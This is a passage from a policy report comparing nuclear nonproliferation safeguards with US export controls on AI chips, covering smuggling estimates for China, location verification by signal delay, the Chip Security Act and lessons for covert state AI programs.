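Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. American agencies underestimated the weapons program in 51.5% of assessments when the country had no power reactor running or under construction, but in only 14.8% when it had one. He takes this as evidence that a civilian nuclear program attracts attention and makes weapons work harder to hide.

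That is plausible, but the agencies were hardly more accurate about countries with power reactors. About 37% of their assessments were correct for those countries, against 33% for countries without reactors. They overestimated the programs of countries with reactors 48.1% of the time, against 15.2% for countries without. Suspicion of a civilian program reduces the risk of missing a bomb program, but it also produces false alarms.

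### Countries that gave up

The best evidence that supplier controls stopped a weapons effort, rather than pushing it elsewhere, comes from countries that wanted foreign fuel more than a bomb.

Sweden designed its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to provide plutonium for weapons. But by the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. These reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons and came with American inspections. The United States had kept the fuel cheap to encourage this choice, and the price moved Sweden toward inspected supplies. Israel, by contrast, had paid extra to avoid inspections.

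Taiwan and South Korea also depended on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials argued for accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it agreed not to build a reprocessing plant.

Miller dates the end of the weapons programs in Taiwan and South Korea to the late 1970s. That is too early for Taiwan, which had a secret reprocessing plant in the 1980s. Miller also concedes that these were easy cases, because Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea were allies or friends of the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American military protection, and Sweden had other reasons for giving up its plans.

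Inspection mattered in these countries more because their electricity supply depended on accepting it than because it could catch a diversion. Suppliers had no such leverage over India's CIRUS reactor, which did not need foreign fuel.

### Supplied material and supplied knowledge

Inspectors can count fuel rods to check that a country has not diverted supplied material. The supplier's training can still help that country build a bomb, because inspectors cannot take back what its engineers have learned.

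The Soviet Union is thought to have trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists, according to *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a 2008 dissertation by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. North Korea then built its own plutonium reactor. Even if all the Soviet fuel had been accounted for, the Soviet Union would still have contributed to the North Korean bomb by training its scientists.

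India combined supplied material with supplied knowledge. Fuhrmann writes that India bought chemical processing equipment from the United States and Europe, and that American training significantly helped its reprocessing work. In 1964 India completed a reprocessing plant, which it needed to separate the plutonium produced in CIRUS.

Suppliers can send people as well as designs. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational, according to Kroenig. They could pass on practical skills that blueprints don't contain, such as how to keep a fast-spinning centrifuge from crashing.

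But foreign training can also weaken a weapons program. Hymans (2023) studied Yugoslavia, which received generous nuclear aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when controls were minimal. He argues that its scientists' foreign ties made them more likely to object to the government's plans or leave the country, and that this hastened the program's collapse. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to assume that every trained scientist brings a country closer to a bomb.

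### Does civilian aid lead to weapons programs?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is the best-known statistical case against civilian nuclear aid. Using more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving peaceful aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that aid builds up equipment and skills until a weapon becomes a realistic option, and that this includes aid suppliers often consider harmless, such as training scientists or building power reactors.

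His dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, estimates that each additional agreement a country had received raised its rate of starting a weapons program by 11%. Argentina went from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978, the year he gives for the start of its program. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase in the rate at 88%, or eight times 11%, but the increases compound in his model, which gives about 130%.

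Other factors mattered more. Having a long-term military rival raised the rate by 868%, and having a developed industry raised it by 325%.

The 11% estimate for agreements depends heavily on which other factors the model includes. Without any other variables, an extra agreement raises the rate by only about 1.7%. The model that produced the 11% uses 12 variables to explain the start of at most 13 weapons programs, far too few programs for precise estimates. The count of agreements also gives a training agreement as much weight as an agreement to supply a reactor.

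Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal. In his own study, Kroenig counted only what he calls sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. He deliberately left out scientific exchanges, research reactors and power reactors, which are central to Fuhrmann's argument.

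Using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times the risk without it. Among countries that already had a weapons program, the increase was 338%. When he compared recipients with similar countries that received no such assistance, the estimate rose to more than 1,200%.

These large percentages rest on very few countries. Twelve received sensitive assistance, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons by 2000. The result held when Kroenig removed each of these three in turn, but some of his coding is harder to defend. He lists Egypt as a recipient of French reprocessing aid from 1980, but elsewhere says it failed to get a bomb because it could not find a supplier. He also counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974 because of the French reprocessing plant,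 although France never finished it and Pakistan's first bomb material came from centrifuges.

The IAEA also provides technical aid. Miller reports that a 2014 study by Brown and Kaplow linked the agency's aid on the nuclear fuel cycle to a higher likelihood of proliferation. If that is right, the agency's aid may have raised the risk that its inspectors were trying to reduce.

Miller himself was more optimistic about nuclear energy. He compared how likely countries with and without power reactors were to start a weapons program between 1954 and 2000. The table gives his figures, with the number of programs calculated from the other two columns.

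| Power reactor | Country-years | Programs started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons program. If we also count reactors under construction, countries with reactors were about two and a half times as likely as others to start one. When Miller accounted for wealth and industry, that difference shrank to an estimated 40% higher odds for countries with nuclear energy, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold in the same model.

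Miller is right that these data do not support a strong link, but they cannot rule one out either. With only four programs in one group and 11 in the other, a standard calculation gives a 95% range for the unadjusted ratio from about 0.8 to 8. The data are therefore consistent with nuclear energy having made weapons programs anywhere from slightly less likely to several times more likely.

Fuhrmann and Miller also disagree less than their titles suggest. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Research reactors such as CIRUS count as aid in Fuhrmann's study but not as energy programs in Miller's. Both could be right if research aid and training encourage weapons programs while large power stations make a country dependent on foreign fuel.

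### Few cases and self-selection

Few countries have sought a bomb, so recoding one or two of them can change these studies' results. When Miller removed Iran, for example, an apparent link between energy programs and weapons programs lost most of its statistical support.

Historians do not agree on which countries belong on the list. Fuhrmann used two published sets of dates, one of which has Iraq's program starting in 1973 and the other in 1982. Sweden, Taiwan, Yugoslavia and Romania appear only in one set, and Libya only in the other.

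More data would not solve the problem of self-selection, because governments choose which aid to seek and which rules to accept. Sweden, for example, wanted nuclear energy partly because it was considering a bomb. Cases like this make aid look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers may also offer the most help to countries they trust, which would make aid look safer than it is.

The same difficulty arises in judging whether NPT membership prevents proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes countries that joined because they had no interest in a bomb from those that joined reluctantly and then found the treaty restrictive. The two groups look identical in the data, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

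Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in 2016 by comparing treaty members with similar non-members. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers this the most credible estimate so far. But researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, such as wealth or rivalries, not on their leaders' private intentions.

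These studies are also a poor test of inspection. Fuhrmann counted agreements, Kroenig counted sensitive transfers and Miller counted reactors, but none measured how closely anyone inspected the supplies. In Kroenig's list, the Soviet Union helped China, France helped Israel and China helped Pakistan, all without effective inspection, and all three recipients built weapons. France also helped Japan with reprocessing, but Japan accepted inspectors and built no weapons. The pattern is suggestive, but Japan also had American protection and a large nuclear industry that depended on imported uranium, so it might not have built a bomb even without inspections of its plant.

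## Exported AI chips: how many were diverted and what tracking could show

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but once chips are exported, it relies mostly on the buyer's word about where they go. This is closer to a peaceful-use pledge than to regular inspection. The highest estimate of how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 is more than five times the lowest, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. In December 2026 Congress was close to voting on a bill that would make companies verify where their exported chips are.

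### What the United States restricts

AI chips do huge numbers of calculations at once, which suits them to training and running AI models. Only a few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designed nearly all the chips in the known smuggling cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of the smuggling, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Based on its figures, a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s, and an older A100 as about a third of one.

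The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the department began requiring a license for the H20. It eased this restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

The rules loosened further after President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Since January 2026 the department has reviewed license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia still may not sell its Blackwell chips to China.

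A license does not always lead to a sale. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from less advanced chips in China.

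### Who checks the buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, approves a license for a stated buyer and destination. It checks whether the chips went there using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and some inspections abroad. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that this system could not be expected to stop all smuggling, and that the aim was to find and break up the large rings.

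American officers have few chances to intercept smuggled chips because factories outside the United States make most of them. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. According to Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another country that can import the chips legally. The company sends them on to China and disappears. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so American investigators can expect little help there.

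Nvidia also vets its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that a global team evaluates sales and looks for warning signs, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A company inspection may not look for smuggling, however. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases.

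### The known cases

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
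| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases therefore make up almost 90% of the total, and both are uncertain. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, but they also allege that the front company had no capacity to use so many servers and that most of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

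The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, is that some of its chips are unaccounted for. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China, which would reduce the total for the known cases to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

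Few people now dispute that large-scale smuggling takes place. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer), but on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, cites a February Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

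### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

The known cases account for less than half of the middle figure. The other 380,000 or so come from a model, and the split is approximate because the model also discounts some of the allegations. The model estimates the same total in two ways.

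The first estimate starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI reduced the alleged amounts to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how the estimate changes with the detection rate, using 130,000 H100-equivalents as an illustrative figure for the chips in known cases that actually reached China.

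| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | about 160,000 |

Nobody has measured the share of smuggled AI chips that is detected. Epoch AI gives its 90% range for this share as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note, a discrepancy that would make a large difference to the low end of the estimated total smuggled. It argues that detection is more likely than for many other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

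The second method starts with sales inside China. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and allowed for much larger sellers while the H20 restriction was in force. It then added chips that users imported directly, which it estimated at about a fifth of the total. Its median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

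The two results are close but not fully independent, because some cases appear in both data sets and both methods rely on the same few press investigations. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, although its own range leaves at least a 5% chance that it is lower. There is good evidence that smugglers moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. A total of 660,000 is a reasonable middle estimate, but half or double that amount would fit the evidence almost as well.

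Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS found in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small, but expected it to grow. It later estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended this estimate to 2025. The table gives the middle figures as Epoch AI reports them.

| Period | Earlier estimate: chips | Earlier estimate: H100-equivalents | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100-equivalents |
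|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI thinks a larger share of the smuggled chips were recent models. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025 while their total computing power tripled, so counting chips alone would have missed most of the growth in computing power.

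None of these figures includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. American rules generally allow this, so it is not diversion, but it gives Chinese developers access to chips they could not legally import.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification is any method of checking where an exported chip is after the sale. The method with the most support times a signal's round trip between the chip and a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server.

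Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply must come from within about 1,000 km, and no part of mainland China is that close to Kuala Lumpur, so this one measurement rules out the mainland.

A slow reply proves much less, because indirect cable routes and busy equipment add delay. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a poor connection in Kuala Lumpur. The server also has to be close enough to the chip to show which country the chip is in. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could receive a 10-millisecond reply from either side. Replies to several servers can narrow down the area.

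A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, broken, switched off or still in its box, so a missing reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. The method can't locate a chip that stays offline in a hidden data center, and it depends on the security of the chip's identity key and software. Even an exact location wouldn't show who was using the chip or for what.

The method would still be a large improvement on the present system. In the Megaspeed case, regular replies from all 136,000 chips would have shown whether they were in Malaysia, where the company has data centers. If 50,000 had stopped replying, BIS would have known which ones to look for and roughly when they disappeared.

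The cost seems modest. According to Transformer, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the software update might cost less than $1 million. They thought the system would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented cloud servers, which could cost less.

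### The CSET comparison

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal delay with other ways of locating chips. They judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only two methods met all four criteria.

| Kind of method | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
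| Mail-in inspection | No |
| Video inspection | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation | Only by signal delay, not by GPS or by mapping the network |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some fell short on accuracy or verifiability too. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but it comes from a model and doesn't show what share of real smuggling either method would catch. Feldgoise said that signal delay had serious limitations and that nobody could know how much smuggling it would deter. He recommended keeping physical inspections as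 a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

The two methods work well together because signal delay can monitor many chips cheaply and an inspector can find out why some have stopped responding. If BIS used signal delay without inspectors, it might collect a long list of missing chips and do little about them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification, which is now voluntary for companies, a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports.

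Besides signal delay, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site and periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips. It also lets the department approve other mechanisms. Faisal reports that inventory monitoring could satisfy the law too, which would be a weakness because CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough.

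Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, rightly criticizes the word "periodic". A company that knows when auditors will come can prepare for them, as Iraq planned to do in 1990. She would require random or short-notice visits. She also objects to the one-year deadline. Cotton's original bill allowed only 180 days.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the act. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

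The actions of Nvidia, the largest seller, are better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. BIS will be able to audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The announcement does not show how well the tool would work against a determined smuggler. The rule also applies only to certain cloud companies, so it may not reach a middleman who buys servers just to resell them.

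Industry groups also warn that tracking could drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they suspect that American chips contain a hidden way to spy on them or shut them down. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Supporters answer that measuring signal delay to locate a chip needs no "kill switch" and doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it processes. This answers the technical objection, but customers may still distrust the chips. For now they have few alternatives, because Chinese chips lag behind in quality and quantity.

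Some companies support the act, including GeoComply, according to a repost of *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it would presumably gain business from the act.

Lawmakers tried to pass the act as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) lists it among three chip measures planned for the Senate's version in July. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In November, lawmakers told Reuters that Congress had become more likely to act after news of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

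By 3 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures, and Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed, Faisal reports. House Republicans then published the text of the defense bill, which would require the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for the most advanced chips to companies from China and several other countries. It would also cap sales of other covered chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). RIA's 9 December report does not mention tracking, and the bill was not yet law.

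Even if the act passes in December 2026, the department could take until December 2027 to require tracking. The March version covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries that occur after the rule takes effect, so it would do little about chips already smuggled into China.

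## What the nuclear record predicts for covert AI programs

A covert AI program is AI development that a state hides from a supplier or from the other parties to an agreement. No such program appears to be publicly known. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats a secret national project only as a hypothetical, and the known smuggling cases involve companies and brokers. Armed forces surely keep some AI work secret, but that breaks no promise, and no treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI. The nuclear cases can suggest what to expect, but there is therefore little direct evidence to test those predictions.

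| Prediction | Nuclear basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| States will seldom misuse monitored chips at declared sites | Inspected power reactors in Pakistan and India | Several cases of banned work on chips whose activity outsiders were monitoring |
| Some buyers will divert chips sold on a promise | CIRUS and Dimona | Location checks that find nearly all such chips where the buyers said they were |
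| Determined states will turn to domestic chips, older stocks or rented computing | Pakistan's centrifuges, Iraq's secret enrichment | States that lose their foreign supply and give up, although other routes are open |
| A state may seize monitored chips once it is ready to expel inspectors | North Korea in 2002, Iraq's plan of 1990 | Several states that expel inspectors and then leave the chips idle |

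### Monitored chips at declared sites

Governments rarely diverted nuclear supplies that were under inspection, partly because inspectors might have caught them and partly because they had better sources. A government with enough unmonitored chips would likewise have little reason to divert monitored ones to a covert program. Nobody can test this yet, because no international body inspects data centers.

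Monitors would have to check what the chips are used for as well as where they are. Iraq would have had to remove its inspected fuel from storage to use it in a bomb, but a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack. In this respect, chips are more like the inspected research reactors in Iraq and South Korea, where scientists secretly made small amounts of plutonium without inspectors noticing at the time.

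Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to check what chips are doing: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They expect states could circumvent all three until researchers have made much more progress. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

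*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also suggests a cruder option, which is to cut the power to any chips whose use monitors cannot verify and then check that they stay off. That would work, but a country would give up the use of expensive equipment. The prediction is therefore fairly safe for sites where monitors can see what the chips compute, and much less safe where they can see only the chips' location.

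### Chips sold on a promise

Good evidence already supports this prediction. Smugglers had probably brought between 450,000 and 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, depending on which central estimate is right. That is about as much computing power as China had bought legally, or somewhat more.

It is also only 2–3% of the world's total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. India and Israel each made bomb material in a reactor built with supplies they had promised to use peacefully, whereas most exported chips probably stay with the buyers who ordered them. The prediction for chips is that some will be diverted from a very large trade, not that a typical buyer will cheat.

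A chip buyer's promise is probably even less reliable than a nuclear buyer's. Nuclear buyers were governments, which still had to deal with the supplier after breaking their word, while a chip buyer may be a shell company that disappears after the sale. Mandatory location checks would be the first good test of buyers' promises, because they would show how many chips are missing, including those investigators haven't found.

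### Domestic chips, older stocks and rented computing

China has gotten computing power in several ways despite export controls, though mostly in the open. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much came from each source. The shares in the table use the middle estimates.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
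| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

About two-thirds of the total therefore comes from routes that do not require importing finished chips. A second estimate for the same newsletter, based on what Chinese AI models need for training and use, gave nearly the same total. The figure for rented computing is the least certain because cloud companies do not disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers.

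Almost half of China's legal purchases, about 218,000 H100-equivalents, were chips that Nvidia and its competitor AMD sold before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Later export rules cannot affect these chips because they are already in China.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90% before the controls to about 50% in May 2025, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). China had already named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 national AI plan, five years before the controls. So while the drop looks like displacement, the controls made an existing alternative more important rather than creating one, as with Pakistan's centrifuges.

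China's experience is also weaker evidence about covert programs than about ordinary demand. A company that wants to run a chatbot can rent chips in Malaysia without much risk. A state that rented chips abroad for a secret project would have to trust the data center's owner, who could notice unusual work or cut off the service, so it would more likely use chips it had made itself or bought long before.

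### China's own chips in late 2026

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon make most of the rest. The count dates from early 2026. Output has probably grown since then, but the current rate is uncertain.

The reports since then are mostly about market share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the domestic market. Huawei's Eric Xu says the Ascend line already outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but this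 is easier because Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best chips there. A large market share is also little evidence of how many chips there are, because the market is short of them.

Huawei is bringing out new chip models faster than planned and expects to release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). But Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company admitted in September that supply cannot keep up.

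Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that chips were scarce partly because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Reportedly, fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Export controls also limited China's access to the fast memory that AI chips need. A 910C had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B200, and developers complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. Some of this may have improved by late 2026, but Huawei's admission suggests that it still cannot make enough chips.

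Some of these "domestic" chips were partly made abroad. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. TSMC says it followed the rules. A 910C combines two dies, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would have needed about 1.9 million dies. If both figures are right, the diverted dies could have been enough for nearly all of those chips.

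That would make Huawei's early chips domestic only in roughly the sense that Pakistan's centrifuges were. It would also mean that past output is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make without help. A covert program that relied on domestic chips might still depend on foreign suppliers, who could reveal its existence.

### Seizing monitored chips

North Korea let inspectors watch its fuel rods for eight years and then expelled them. Iraq planned to take its inspected fuel once its weapon design was nearly complete. A state that had agreed to monitoring of a large data center could later seize it in the same way, but there is no evidence on this yet because no data centers are under international inspection. Since the prediction is only that a state may do this, a long period without a seizure would be only weak evidence against it.

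How much warning other governments would get depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a state that seized H100 chips would need to reach three of these limits, assuming it ran the chips at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Limit on operations | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
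|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 10 months |

Other governments had almost four years between North Korea's expulsion of inspectors and its first nuclear test. They could have less than a day before a state broke an agreement with the strictest limit in the table, but would have most of a year with the loosest, even if the state had seized 100,000 chips. A single run past a limit is less dangerous than a bomb, and the state might need many more runs to gain anything important.

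Some proposals include a switch that would let suppliers disable chips remotely, which they could not do with highly enriched uranium. Even without a switch, a supplier could stop sending spare parts and software updates. Canada's cut-off severely affected the Karachi reactor, but it is unclear whether a similar cut-off would affect chips as badly. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not repair large clusters of smuggled chips, but that other engineers might be able to.

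### Where the comparison fails

The IAEA can raise the alarm over 8 kg of missing plutonium because a country normally has few places to get any and no innocent reason to lose it. But chips are mass-market goods that companies buy, resell and scrap all the time. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5% of the world's total, so an accounting system that found 99% of all chips could still miss two clusters of that size.

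Chips also become outdated, whereas uranium that Iran enriched in 2021 will be just as useful for a weapon in 2041. A B200 from 2024 does as much computing as seven or eight A100s from 2020. A state relying on a hidden stock would therefore fall further behind every year unless it kept adding chips, and each purchase would be another chance to catch it. For this reason, controls on new chips are more valuable than controls on new uranium.

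AI chip production is much more concentrated than the production of nuclear material and reactors. India had its own uranium mines, and North Korea could build a reactor from a published British design. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on TSMC, on three makers of high-speed memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced circuit-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a known data center. Their plan would also halt production at any factory that monitors could not track. Applying it to factories in China would require China's consent.

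Remote use makes chips harder to safeguard than plutonium, because a government has to possess plutonium to make a bomb with it but can use a chip on another continent. Even a perfect record of chip locations would therefore have to be combined with records of cloud customers, which would be only as reliable as the checks on the companies that rent the chips.

Finally, chips leave less evidence than nuclear material. In North Korea, inspectors used dust to work out what nuclear activity had taken place years before they arrived. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees no obvious equivalent for AI. An inspector who arrives after a training run may find no evidence of it unless a chip or the data center keeps a log that nobody can alter.

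### Finding hidden computing capacity

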